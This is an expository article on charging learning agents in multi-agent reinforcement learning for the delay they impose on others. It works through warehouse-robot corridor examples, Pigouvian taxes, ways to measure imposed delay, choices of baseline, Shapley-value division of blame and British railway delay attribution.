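# Charging learning agents for the delay they impose on others

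## Why an agent that holds up others may need to be charged for it

A delay charge is a term in a learning program's reward that penalises the program for some or all of the delay it causes others. Designers use delay charges, or similar terms, where many machines share a space and can get in each other's way, such as robots in a warehouse or traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. Economists have long proposed taxing factories for their smoke for much the same reason.

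### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent is a program that chooses actions and learns from the reward, a number it receives after each action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. It starts by acting more or less at random and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that brings the largest total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward can depend on what the others do.

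The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a warehouse in which a hundred robots, each controlled by its own agent, fetch items from storage racks. The designer can reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or reward all hundred whenever any of them completes one. Individual rewards make the setting what *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls "mixed-motive", meaning that the robots' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

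A single controller for the whole warehouse would avoid the clash by ordering one robot out of another's path. But the number of joint actions grows quickly as robots are added. Albrecht and colleagues count 216 for only three robots with six actions each. In some applications, such as city driving, no central controller can steer every machine. So each agent often has to act on its own policy, and how that policy treats the other agents depends heavily on the reward.

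### A robot in a corridor

One of the warehouse robots, A, is at its shelf in a corridor one lane wide, and another, B, needs to get through. A can move aside, let B pass and return, which takes A 4 steps. If A stays, B has to go round by another aisle, which takes 12 extra steps.

| | Steps A loses | Steps B loses | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| A moves aside | 4 | 0 | 4 |

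Suppose A's reward is minus one for every step A itself loses. A then gets 0 for staying and −4 for moving aside, so it stays, and better training only makes it stay more reliably. The two robots together lose 12 steps instead of 4.

Those 12 steps are the imposed delay, the extra time others need because of one agent, compared with a stated baseline. Here the baseline is the case where A is out of the way. The delay is an externality, an effect, good or bad, that an agent's action has on others and that is missing from its own reward. A delay charge includes the delay in A's reward by subtracting it, multiplied by a weight that sets how much others' time counts. At a weight of 1, A loses 12 by staying and 4 by moving aside, so it moves. In this corridor, any weight above one third would have the same result.

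*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes essentially the same case with a key. Two agents in a small grid world each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. The first agent learns, and the second follows a fixed routine. When the first agent was rewarded only for its own result, it left with the key. It lost 24 points and the second agent lost 123, of which 100 came from never finishing its task. When the first agent took one more step to return the key, it lost one more point, and the second agent's loss fell by 90 points to 33. The grid world is a toy, and that ratio is far more lopsided than in most real corridors, but ordinary training did produce the selfish policy.

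In some blockages, no agent gains by holding up the others. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes two agents that start equally far from a door. Each takes its own shortest path, so they arrive together and neither ever gets through. Both would gain if one of them hung back. The proposed fix is to vary the penalty for a step slightly across the floor, which breaks the tie without anyone having to measure a delay. The corridor is harder to fix because A does gain by staying.

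### Pigou's tax and the problem of side effects

Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* distinguishes the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from the social net product, which includes everyone's gains and losses. The two differ when someone who is paid to serve a customer incidentally harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. Pigou's examples include a landowner whose game preserve sends rabbits over the neighbour's fields, and motor cars that wear out the road. The injured party has no contract with anybody involved, so rewriting contracts will not help. The state can correct the difference with a tax, or with a bounty where the incidental effects are good. Pigou cited the British petrol duty and car licence tax, whose proceeds went to the roads.

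Economists often credit Pigou with the congestion toll because of a 1920 passage about carts crowding onto one of two roads. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that this is a misreading. Pigou used the two roads to illustrate diminishing returns in a competitive industry, in a discussion that assumed there were no external effects, and he dropped the example from the second edition. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s and successfully used it as the starting point for road tolls.

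In a 1924 reply to Pigou, the economist Frank Knight argued that if a private firm owned the crowded road, it would set an efficient price for its use, and no tax would be necessary. The same reasoning applies to the warehouse corridor if A has a right to its spot and B can buy passage. Any price between 4 and 12 steps' worth of reward would leave both better off. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models such payments between two learners. One of them, the principal, offers a transfer that is added to the other's reward and subtracted from its own. In the simulations, even coarse incentives could correct inefficient learning.

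Charging A or paying A can get it to move, but the two differ in who ends up poorer. That difference matters a good deal when the agents drive different people's cars, but hardly at all when one company owns both robots.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raises the same idea with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its path. The paper points out that an objective covering one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others. It discusses penalties for changing the environment at all, then notes that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what people really care about, avoiding negative externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need ..."

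The proxy is not good enough in the corridor. Amodei and colleagues consider a version of the penalty that compares the agent's effects with those of a passive policy, such as a robot standing in place. By that measure, A has no side effects while it stands at its shelf, even though it delays B by 12 steps.

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, brought Pigou's tax into MARL explicitly, as a form of reward shaping, meaning terms that a designer adds to a reward to change what an agent learns or how fast. They define an agent's externality as a shortfall:

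externality of agent i = total reward under the best joint action − total reward when agent i acts otherwise

A tax based on this quantity makes cooperation the better choice for both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would otherwise do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the corridor, the shortfall is −4 − (−12) = 8 if B takes its detour when A stays. A charge of 8 is enough to make A move.

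But 8 is less than the 12 steps B lost, because the formula subtracts the 4 steps A saved, which A's own reward already includes. This double counting can lead A to make the wrong choice. If moving aside delayed A by 7 steps, the shortfall would be only 5, so A would stay and accept the charge. The two robots would then lose 12 steps instead of 7. Charging A for the delay it imposes on B, with nothing subtracted, avoids this problem.

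### The argument for charging, premise by premise

Spelled out, the case for charging A needs four premises:

1. B's delay is a real cost.
2. That cost is missing from A's reward.
3. A can avoid the delay more cheaply than B can bear it.
4. A learner responds to what its reward contains.

If all four conditions hold, adding the delay to A's reward should make A move aside, which gains the group 8 steps, but any of the four can fail.

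The charge assumes that delaying B does harm, which may not be true. If B was heading to a packing station with a long queue, it might have spent those 12 steps waiting there anyway. Nobody would then lose anything by the detour, and the charge would make A give up 4 steps for no benefit. Counting the steps of delay doesn't show whether the delay matters.

*A's reward leaves out B's delay.* If A's reward already includes B's time, a charge counts that time twice. Suppose both robots receive the sum of their rewards, moving aside takes A 20 steps, staying delays B by 12, and the designer adds a charge for the full delay. Staying now lowers A's reward by 24 and moving lowers it by 20, so A moves, and the group loses 20 steps to save 12.

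Sometimes an agent's own reward reflects only part of the harm it causes. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) contrasts two test games. In one, an agent's high-value action benefits the agent and creates a nuisance for its neighbours, which doesn't affect the agent's own reward. In the other, agents that pick the same resource split its value, so an agent that crowds in lowers its own reward along with everyone else's. If a resource is worth 10 and a second agent joins the first, the newcomer gets 5 and the first agent loses 5. The newcomer's reward reflects the crowding, since it gets 5 where it might have had 10, but doesn't include the first agent's loss.

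A should move only if moving takes fewer steps than B's detour. If the detour were only 3 steps, A should stay at its shelf, since moving takes 4. A charge equal to the delay would lead A to stay without further instruction, because A loses less by accepting a charge of 3 than by moving. A flat fine for blocking might not, because it doesn't vary with the length of the delay.

Agents also differ in how much reward they lose by giving way. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) study agents that share a cost budget, and object that a uniform penalty ignores how much reward each agent sacrifices to comply. Their method learns each agent's share of the penalty. Across four test environments with 3 to 400 agents, it improved average social welfare by up to 29% over methods with uniform or agent-specific penalties. Finding an agent that loses little by yielding can therefore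 be well worth doing, and that agent is not always the one holding up the others.

The premise that looks safest, that a learner responds to what its reward contains, is only roughly true. Training finds policies that do well on the reward among those it tries, and it can miss better ones. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) describes robots that reached their goals and never left them, even where leaving would have raised every robot's reward.

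The agent also has to be able to observe what it is being charged for. The agents at the door in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* observe only their own location and target, not each other, and the paper names poor observations, alongside poor rewards, as a source of such behaviour. Suppose A cannot see B coming, and B turns up on one visit in five. The average charge for staying is then 2.4 steps, while moving aside every time takes 4, so A will stay despite the charge.

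### A charge, a team reward and a cost for frustration

Designers have other ways to put the interests of the delayed into a reward, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A delay charge is tied to a particular effect of a particular agent. In the robot path-finding system of *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024), a robot is penalized 0.3 for each step it takes before reaching its goal, 2 for a collision, and 1 for each other robot it blocks. A robot blocks another by shutting it off from its goal or significantly lengthening its best path. The blocking charge is rather coarse because it depends on how many robots are held up, but not for how long. Once a detour is long enough to count as blocking, the charge is the same whether the detour is 12 steps or 40.

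A team reward gives every agent the sum or average of all the agents' rewards. In the corridor it works as well as a full charge, since A receives −12 if it stays and −4 if it moves, and the designer doesn't have to measure who delayed whom. But as Du and colleagues explain, agents cannot tell from a single shared reward whose action earned it. With many agents this becomes a problem, because in a warehouse of a hundred robots, A's 8-step improvement is lost among the effects of everything else that happened at the same time. Sartoretti and colleagues briefly tried joint rewards for robots near one another and saw no noticeable difference in behaviour.

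Designers can also combine individual and shared rewards. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives each robot 0.5 when it first reaches its own goal, and gives every robot a further 1 if all of them are at their goals at once. A robot that blocks another forfeits the larger bonus, even though the reward has no term for blocking.

A frustration term is a penalty for being held up that is not proportional to the time lost. One delay of 12 steps and twelve delays of 1 step add up to the same total, so a plain delay charge is the same for both. If the penalty is the square of each delay, the long delay adds 144 and the twelve short ones add 12 in total.

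In traffic control, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) uses a similar penalty. Its agents are traffic lights, and each one's penalty is the length of its queues plus a multiple of the vehicles' accumulated waiting time. Queue length, added up over time, already counts every second each vehicle stands still. The waiting term gives more weight to vehicles that have waited longer, and is intended to keep a few from waiting indefinitely while the junction as a whole runs well. The paper omits this term for Monaco's irregular street network, where road lengths and capacities differ so much that the term often makes the reward too erratic to learn from.

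"Frustration" has another meaning in the literature that is easy to confuse with this one. *I Feel I Feel You* (2020) describes a video-game opponent whose frustration level rises when the player slips out of its sight or hits it, which pushes the opponent towards riskier paths. This frustration level changes how the obstructed agent behaves. It puts no penalty on the player who did the obstructing, so it gives nobody a reason to move aside.

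## Measuring how much delay one agent causes another

The delay charge in the corridor needed one number, the 12 steps B loses when A stays at its shelf. With two robots and a known detour, that number is easy to find. In a busy warehouse A may hold up many robots at once, some of them indirectly, so the general definition adds up the effects on everyone else:

imposed delay of agent i = sum over every other agent j of (time j needs with i present − time j needs in the baseline)

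Suppose robot B reaches its goal in 32 steps with robot A at its shelf, and would reach it in 20 with A out of the way. A then delays B by 12 steps. If B's detour also makes a third robot wait 3 steps at a crossing and lets a fourth reach a packing station 5 steps sooner, the total delay A causes is 12 + 3 − 5 = 10 steps.

A simulator can record the 32 steps, but the designer has to estimate the 20 steps because they did not happen. Researchers have done this by searching the map, rerunning the simulation or, for simple systems, using a formula.

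### Taking one robot off the map

PRIMAL, the 2018 path-finding system of Sartoretti and colleagues, uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest path from each robot's current position to its goal. It then removes one other robot from the map and searches again. If the new path is more than 10 steps shorter, the removed robot counts as blocking and loses 2 points of reward for staying on its own goal. A robot loses 0.3 points for an ordinary move, so the blocking penalty is as much as it would lose for nearly seven moves.

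Sartoretti and colleagues can count a robot as blocking even when another robot still has a route, because each robot sees only a 10-by-10 patch of the map around itself. If a detour leaves that patch, the robot cannot tell whether it is open, and sending the robot to look makes little sense when the blocker could step aside. The threshold of 10 steps matches the width of the patch.

In the corridor, B's 12-step detour exceeds the threshold. If the detour were 9 steps, it would not exceed the threshold, and A would not be charged for staying, even though A could still move aside in only 4 steps.

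The length of the detour does affect the total penalty over an episode, because A is penalised again at every step in which it stays and blocks B. Suppose B turns round at once and takes the detour. Each step brings B one step nearer its goal by the long way and takes it one step further from it by the short way, so the saving from removing A shrinks by 2 moves. A saving of 12 moves falls to 10 after one step, and A loses 2 points in total. A saving of 40 moves takes 15 steps to fall to 10, and A loses 30 points. At 0.3 points per move, B loses 3.6 points from the short detour and 12 from the long one. PRIMAL's penalty is therefore too low for the short detour and far too high for the long one, if the penalty is meant to match B's loss.

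Sartoretti and colleagues chose this blocking penalty after their trial of joint rewards failed. They also had doubts about a shared critic, a single network that estimates how well the whole group is doing. A robot entering a long hallway may not be able to see that it is a dead end, so a sharp drop in the critic's estimate would only confuse its learning. The blocking penalty has a similar problem, since a robot may not see which robots it is delaying. PRIMAL's network therefore has an extra output that learns to predict whether the robot is blocking another.

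The three training aids were the blocking penalty, imitation of a central planner, and a preference for small, crowded training maps. When the researchers removed any one of them, it took longer for all the robots to reach their goals. The penalty evidently helped, but the researchers did not compare it with another threshold or with a charge for each step of delay. Even with all three aids, PRIMAL began to struggle beyond 8 robots on a small map dense with obstacles, where the central planner could handle 64.

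Path removal has two weaknesses. It treats every robot as parked where it stands, so a robot that will move away in two steps counts as a permanent obstacle. And if two robots stand one behind the other in a corridor, removing either one leaves the corridor blocked, so neither counts as blocking it. A delay with several causes therefore needs a rule for dividing it among them.

### Counting the robots held up

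Later systems from the same line of research kept the penalty but changed its size. *SCRIMP* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) sets it at 1 point. Its robots see only one cell in each direction, so they are even less likely to notice a blockage on their own. They exchange messages and, like PRIMAL's robots, learn to predict when they are in the way.

*ALPHA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the penalty of 1 by the number of robots blocked. *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* does the same, and describes the penalty as proportionate to the inconvenience caused. But at any one step, the blocker loses 3 points for making three robots' paths moderately longer and only 1 point for leaving one robot with no way out.

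The paper also uses blocking counts to evaluate trained policies, which may be a better use for such a coarse measure. In mazes with eight robots, the simplest version of the system had about 27 blockages per episode and the full version about 0.5. Nearly all the robots reached their goals in both cases (7.4 and 8.0 out of 8), so counting only arrivals would have missed most of the difference.

PRIMAL's direct successor, *PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2020), dropped the penalty for blocking. It penalises a robot for time and collisions and rewards it for reaching its goal. In its settings a robot either disappears when it arrives or immediately gets a new goal, so no robot parks on its goal for good. Robots can still meet head-on in a corridor, but Damani and colleagues argue that rewards cannot effectively teach the conventions needed to avoid this. They give each robot a map that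 marks a corridor entrance when another robot is about to come out of it, and train the robot directly not to enter. These conventions raised the number of goals reached per step by around 10% in teams of 128 or more, but made almost no difference in teams of up to 64.

He, Duhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMAL3*, describe a system that can steer 100,000 simulated robots. Their paper does not list the rewards used in training, so it leaves open whether robots still pay a penalty for blocking. The system does measure blocking, though, and gives the result to the policy as an input. Two of the measures apply when a robot's goal is a cut vertex, a cell whose removal would split the map in two:

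- The hard-blocking count is the number of other robots that could no longer reach their goals if this robot's goal cell were closed.
- The soft-blocking count is the number of other robots whose planned paths run through the cell where this robot now stands.

PRIMAL3 also scores conflicts between pairs of planned paths. Each place where one robot stands still in another's path counts as 5, each head-on meeting counts as 1, and each crossing counts as 0.5.

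These inputs seem useful. In mazes with 64 robots, a version without communication or expert guidance brought every robot to its goal in 48% of trials. That fell to 23.5% when the researchers also removed the map-based inputs. But those inputs include distances and dead ends as well as blocking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of blocking.

An input lets a robot detect that it is in the way but, unlike a penalty, gives it no reason to move. In PRIMAL3, at least part of the reason to move comes from a central planner, whose moves the robots learn to imitate when they are unsure. An input also has to be available whenever the robots run, whereas a designer has to compute a penalty only during training.

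### Running the simulation again without the agent

Path removal uses the map at a single instant. To include later delays, a designer can run the whole simulation twice, once with agent A and once without it. If B's detour makes it late at the packing station and the robots behind it have to wait, the difference between the two runs shows how much of that waiting A caused. A 2026 study of road routing uses this method.

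Everything else has to stay the same. If orders come in at random, both runs need the same orders at the same times, or part of the difference between them will be due to chance. Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, define a customer's effect on a queue by comparing the waiting times of everyone who comes later, with and without that customer, while keeping all other arrivals and service times fixed.

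Suppose robots use a charging point in order of arrival, and one of them needs 6 minutes. Three more robots arrive before the charger would otherwise have run out of work. Each waits 6 minutes longer, for a total of 18 minutes. Without the first robot, the charger would then have stood idle for 4 minutes. That idle time absorbs 4 of the 6 minutes, so the next two robots each wait only 2 minutes longer. The next idle gap absorbs the remaining 2 minutes, so robots that arrive after it are unaffected. The first robot therefore imposes a total delay of 18 + 4 = 22 minutes.

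In a queue, the two runs eventually become identical and the designer can stop counting delay, but in a warehouse of learning robots this may never happen. If one robot turns left in the first run and right in the second, everything after that can differ, and the designer may have to average over many pairs of runs to get a stable figure.

The other agents' habits can also hide a delay. If B has learned to avoid the corridor because A is always there, it will take the long way round even in the run without A. Its time is 32 steps in both runs, so the measured delay is zero even though A caused the detour. To find that delay, the designer would have to train B again in a warehouse without A, which takes far longer than a rerun.

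Even plain reruns take a lot of computation, because measuring the delay caused by each of a hundred agents requires a hundred extra simulations. The difference reward, which compares the group's whole result with and without an agent, requires just as many if the designer computes it with reruns. Reruns are therefore better suited to occasional checks, or to setting an average charge in advance, than to calculating a penalty at every training step.

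### A formula for a queue

For some simple systems, a formula can replace the second run. Suppose robots reach the charging point at random, 8 an hour on average. Charging times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 6 minutes, so the point can serve 10 robots an hour. By a standard result, a robot then spends an average of 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 hours there, including its own charging.

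One might expect an extra robot to cost the others about the same. In fact it costs them four times as much. Write λ for the number of arrivals per hour and μ for the number the charger can serve. All the robots together spend λ/(μ − λ) hours at the charger for every hour that passes, which is 4 in this case. The derivative of this total with respect to λ is μ/(μ − λ)², or 2.5 hours for each extra arrival. The new robot's own time accounts for 0.5 of that. The others bear the rest:

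delay imposed by one more arrival = λ/(μ − λ)² = 8/(10 − 8)² = 2 hours

The result depends heavily on how busy the charger is:

| Arrivals per hour | Robot's own time | Delay it imposes on others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 hours |

A selfish robot considers only the delay in the middle column when it decides whether to charge now or later. At 9 arrivals an hour, that delay is a tenth of the total.

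These are averages over jobs of all lengths. For a job that takes x hours, Jacobovic and Mandjes quote an earlier result by Haviv and Ritov:

mean imposed delay = λx / (2(1 − ρ)) × (λm / (1 − ρ) + x)

Here ρ is the fraction of time the charger is busy, and m is the average of the squared service time. At 8 arrivals an hour, ρ is 0.8 and m is 0.02, so the formula becomes 16x + 20x². A 6-minute job imposes 1.8 hours of delay, and a 12-minute job imposes 4 hours. Because doubling a job's length more than doubles the delay, a flat price per minute would be too low for long jobs.

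The length of the queue when the robot arrives matters even more. In the analysis by Jacobovic and Mandjes, the mean imposed delay at these rates is 40xv + 20x² if v hours of work are already waiting. A 6-minute job imposes a mean delay of 12 minutes on others if the charger is free, and 4.2 hours if an hour of work is waiting. When the queue is long, it takes a long time for an idle gap to absorb the extra 6 minutes, and every robot that arrives in the meantime waits longer.

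An agent can delay others who have not yet arrived. Jacobovic and Mandjes give the example of a hospital bed reserved for urgent patients. If the bed is free, a regular patient can use it without making anyone wait at that moment, but urgent patients may arrive before the treatment ends. Suppose an urgent patient arrives every 5 hours on average, and each needs the bed for 2 hours. Letting a regular patient use the bed for 1 hour then adds about 10 minutes, on average, to urgent patients' combined wait, and letting the patient use it for 3 hours adds an hour and a half. The same calculation applies to a robot that borrows an idle tool.

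The order of service determines which customers a new arrival delays. *Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue under various constraints* (2023) considers a queue in which each new arrival interrupts the job in progress and so delays the customers already present. In a first-come, first-served queue, a new arrival delays only customers who come after it.

Economists want these figures to set prices. *Regulation of a single-server queue with customers who dynamically choose their service* (2020) studies customers who choose how long to occupy the server. A price equal to the average delay they impose, which depends only on the length of the job, leads them to choose the lengths that are best for everyone overall. In 2022, Jacobovic and Mandjes still considered it an open question whether the best price that also varies with the state of the queue has the same form.

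The formula assumes a single server and random arrivals at a steady average rate. If robots notice a long queue and come back later, arrivals no longer have a steady average rate, and the figure of 4.2 hours would be too high.

### Compared with what?

The calculations so far have used absence as the baseline. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, tried two others as well. Their autonomous car plans its motion to minimise a cost, and they add a courtesy term for the effect on one human driver:

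courtesy term = the larger of 0 and (driver's cost given the car's plan − driver's cost in the alternative)

The driver's cost covers safety, speed, comfort and distance to the goal, so it is broader than delay. The paper considers three alternatives, in which the car is absent, does whatever is best for the driver, or carries on as before, for instance by keeping its speed.

In the paper's lane-changing tests, all three alternatives are equivalent because the driver would have continued at a steady speed. A more courteous car either left a larger gap when merging in front of the driver or merged behind.

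The alternatives differ when the driver is the one joining the road. In this simulation, the driver wants to turn right and the car comes straight on from the left. The situation comes from the paper, but the times are invented. The driver needs 3 seconds to turn if the road is clear, 7 if the car goes past first at its normal speed, and 9 if the car slows a little but still goes first.

| Car's plan | Driver's time | Delay if baseline is car absent (3 s) | Delay if baseline is car helping (3 s) | Delay if baseline is car carrying on (7 s) |
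|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 7 s | 4 s | 4 s | 0 s |
| Slows a little, still goes first | 9 s | 6 s | 6 s | 2 s |
| Lets the driver go first | 3 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

If the baseline is the car carrying on as it was, the car incurs no courtesy penalty for keeping its speed, while giving way would delay it. In the simulation, it went first. With either of the other baselines, it slowed down and let the driver go first.

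Absence and helping would differ as baselines if there were other traffic. Suppose a van is following the car, so that the driver would take 5 seconds even if the car were not there. If the car stopped and held up the van, the driver would take only 3 seconds. If the car goes first, the driver takes 7 seconds, which is a delay of 2 seconds compared with absence and 4 compared with helping. Two of those 4 seconds are for failing to hold up the van. In a test by Sun and colleagues on a two-way road, with helping as the baseline and a high weight on courtesy, the car backed up to block the vehicle behind it until the human driver had passed. The courtesy term included the human driver's delay but not the blocked vehicle's.

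The baseline affects the car's choice in the right-turn case only because the courtesy term can't fall below zero. At any given moment, the driver's cost in the alternative is the same for every plan the car considers, so subtracting it can't change which plan is best. Without the floor, letting the driver go first would score −4 in the last column of the table, 4 seconds better than keeping speed, as in the other two columns.

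Sun and colleagues justify the floor with the psychological finding that people mind losses more than they value equal gains. They conclude that the car should avoid causing inconvenience but needs no bonus for doing favours. When an agent affects many others, applying the floor to each of them also changes the total. In the example at the start of this section, the fourth robot's gain of 5 steps would no longer count, and A's imposed delay would be 15 steps instead of 10.

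They also tested whether people drive as if they cared about the trouble they cause others. They fitted models with and without the courtesy term to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway, then tried both on 53 others. The model with the term came closer to what the drivers did. An extra term almost always improves the fit to the first 100 but may not help with new cases, so this is decent evidence that drivers consider the trouble they cause. The researchers caution that a good model of human drivers may not be what an autonomous car should copy.

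### Choices for the designer

Absence is a natural baseline for an agent that could have stayed away, such as a robot that could have recharged later. It makes much less sense for an agent whose work the others need. A busy junction might jam completely without its traffic lights, so almost any timing of the lights would seem to save people time compared with having no lights. A better baseline is a default action, such as the fixed timing already in use. Similarly, if B is waiting for parts that A delivers, removing A from the warehouse also removes the parts. B then does worse without A, and this overall comparison hides the 12-step delay that A causes B in the corridor.

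The choice of default action needs its own justification, because it determines what the agent may do without being charged. The carrying-on baseline in effect gives the car a right to its speed, which is reasonable where the rules of the road already give priority to traffic going straight. In the corridor, the same baseline would give A a right to stay at its shelf, and the 12 steps would count as zero. Amodei and colleagues' comparison with a robot standing in place had the same defect.

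The designer also has to decide whether small delays count. With PRIMAL's threshold, a robot that delays twenty others by 9 steps each is charged nothing, although they lose 180 steps in total. A continuous measure would count these delays, but it would also count errors in the estimate, and path removal can easily be wrong by a few steps because it treats moving robots as parked. A continuous measure also needs a cap, because the delay of a robot that never gets through would otherwise be infinite. An obvious cap is the episode length, which is 256 steps in several of these systems. There is little reason for a threshold when the estimates are good, as in a rerun with the same orders. One reasonable compromise for rough estimates is to ignore the first few steps of delay and charge for each step after that.

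The remaining choice is how far ahead to measure. Sun and colleagues' car plans one second ahead, in 10 steps, so its courtesy term covers only that second. That may be enough for a driver who has to brake, but it would miss most delays in a warehouse. In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' example with a key, the first agent did not harm the second until the second needed the key. Effects in a queue last even longer. If a robot with a 6-minute job joins the charging queue when an hour of work is waiting, the queue takes 5.5 hours on average to clear. The robot imposes an average of 4.2 hours of delay in total, but only about 0.8 hours of that falls on robots that arrive in the first hour.

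A long horizon makes the estimate noisier, because more unrelated events affect the result. PRIMAL3 deals with this by multiplying the score for each conflict by 0.9 for every step between the robot and the place where the paths meet, so a conflict 10 steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. He and colleagues varied this discount factor from 0 to 1 in mazes with 64 robots. When only immediate conflicts counted, between 60.5% and 68% of trials succeeded. With most other settings, around 87% to 91% succeeded, and the best result was 93.5%, at 0.9. The robots use the conflict scores to choose which other robot to coordinate with, not as charges, so the best factor for a delay charge could well be different.

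## Dividing a delay among the agents that caused it

Removing a robot from the map accurately measures the delay it causes when it is the only one in the way. When two robots are in the way, the result can be far too low or far too high. Suppose robots A and B both stand in a corridor, forcing robot C to take a 12-step detour.

If the corridor is one lane wide and A stands behind B, removing just one of them doesn't clear the way, so neither robot is charged for C's 12-step delay. If the corridor is two lanes wide and the robots stand side by side, removing either one opens a lane, so each is charged 12 and the total is 24, twice the delay.

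### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint cost. If the robots arrived one at a time, each would be charged for the delay it added on arrival. A robot's final share is the average of that charge over every possible order of arrival.

In the one-lane corridor, whichever robot arrives first adds 12 steps and the other adds nothing. In the two-lane corridor, the first robot adds nothing, because C can still use the other lane, and the second adds 12. A arrives first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its share is 6 steps in both corridors.

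| | Charge by removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| One behind the other | 0 each, total 0 | 6 each, total 12 |
| Side by side | 12 each, total 24 | 6 each, total 12 |

For n agents, the formula is:

share of agent i = sum over every set S of other agents of w(S) × (delay with S and i present − delay with only S present)

The weight w(S) is |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where |S| is the number of agents in S. This is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i.

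The designer needs to know the delay for every possible set of agents, and n agents form 2ⁿ sets. Ten robots require 1,024 simulations, and twenty require more than a million. The full calculation is infeasible for a warehouse of a hundred robots, but the designer can limit it to the few robots near a blockage, or average over a random sample of orderings of the robots.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways of dividing a group's loss. One of them changes a single agent's policy to the best available and keeps the others fixed, which is much like removing one robot. In one test, four agents all chose the upper level of a graph, and the group lost points because too few had chosen the lower one. Changing one agent at a time assigned more total blame than the loss when any one agent could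 have fixed the problem alone, and no blame when two agents had to switch together. The Shapley values added up to the loss in every case.

A related measure, the Banzhaf index, gives every set the same weight. If two of the four agents have to switch, each agent makes the difference in 3 of the 8 possible sets of the others, so the four shares add up to 1.5 times the loss.

### When the charges should add up

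During training, the charge is subtracted from A's reward and nobody receives it, so the charges don't have to balance. But they must lead A to the right choice, and charges based on the Shapley value can fail to do so.

Suppose A and B stand side by side, and either can move aside in 8 steps. One of them should move, since 8 is less than the 12 steps of delay they cause together. But under the Shapley value each robot is charged only 6 for staying, so both stay. A removal charge of 12 makes it worthwhile for one to move. The other's charge then drops to 0, so it can stay.

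Now suppose they stand one behind the other and B has broken down, so A cannot help C by moving. The removal charge is 0, so A stays. The Shapley charge is 6, so A wastes 4 steps moving aside.

The removal charge gets both cases right because, with the other agents' actions fixed, A's own loss plus its charge rises and falls exactly with the group's total loss. But it can fail when B is in working order and A and B each need 4 steps to move. Both should move, since 8 steps is less than 12, but neither gains by moving alone because C would still be stuck behind the other. Robots that learn by trial and error may rarely try moving at the same time. The Shapley charge does better here because A moves to avoid paying 6, and B, now the only blocker, then moves to avoid paying 12.

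Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can do all of the following:

- assign blame that adds up to the loss
- blame agents equally if they contribute equally
- blame no agent that makes no difference
- never blame an agent more for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the group.

In another of their tests, one agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent received less blame when it acted on at least one incorrect model of its partner than when it acted on a correct one. A learner charged by its Shapley value could therefore gain by acting on an incorrect model.

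Their compromise, called average participation, takes the loss that each set of agents could have avoided, splits it equally among the members that matter, and averages over all the sets. For A and B, the three sets are A alone, B alone and both together. When the robots are side by side, each one's share is (12 + 6)/3 = 6. When one is behind the other, only the pair could have saved any steps, so each share is 6/3 = 2, and 8 of the 12 steps go unassigned. The method never assigns too much blame, but it can assign far too little to compensate C.

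Charges need to add up to the total delay when they are used to set payments. If the robots belong to different companies and C's owner is due compensation, neither 0 nor 24 steps' worth is the right amount. Charges also need to add up if the operator wants a record of how much delay each robot caused. For training alone, the removal charge is usually the better choice, provided the designer checks for blockages that clear only when robots move jointly.

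### Chains of delay, and how Britain's railways divide them

Suppose A delays B by 12 steps, and B, now running late, delays C by 5 at a crossing, for a total of 17. An agent's removal charge is the delay that would not have happened without it, which is 17 for A and 5 for B. These charges add up to 22 because both include C's delay. The Shapley value splits C's delay equally between A and B, so A is charged 14.5 and B 2.5. A simpler rule charges A for all 17 steps because it caused the first delay.

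Britain's railways use this simpler rule. Network Rail has run the track while separate companies run the trains, and they pay each other compensation for delays. The rail regulator's *Delay attribution review* (ORR, 2019) describes the process. A computer measures delay by comparing each train's progress with that day's timetable. When a train is late enough, staff decide whether the delay is a new incident or follows from an earlier one. They give a new incident a cause and a responsible manager, and they add knock-on minutes ("reactionary delay") to the original incident.

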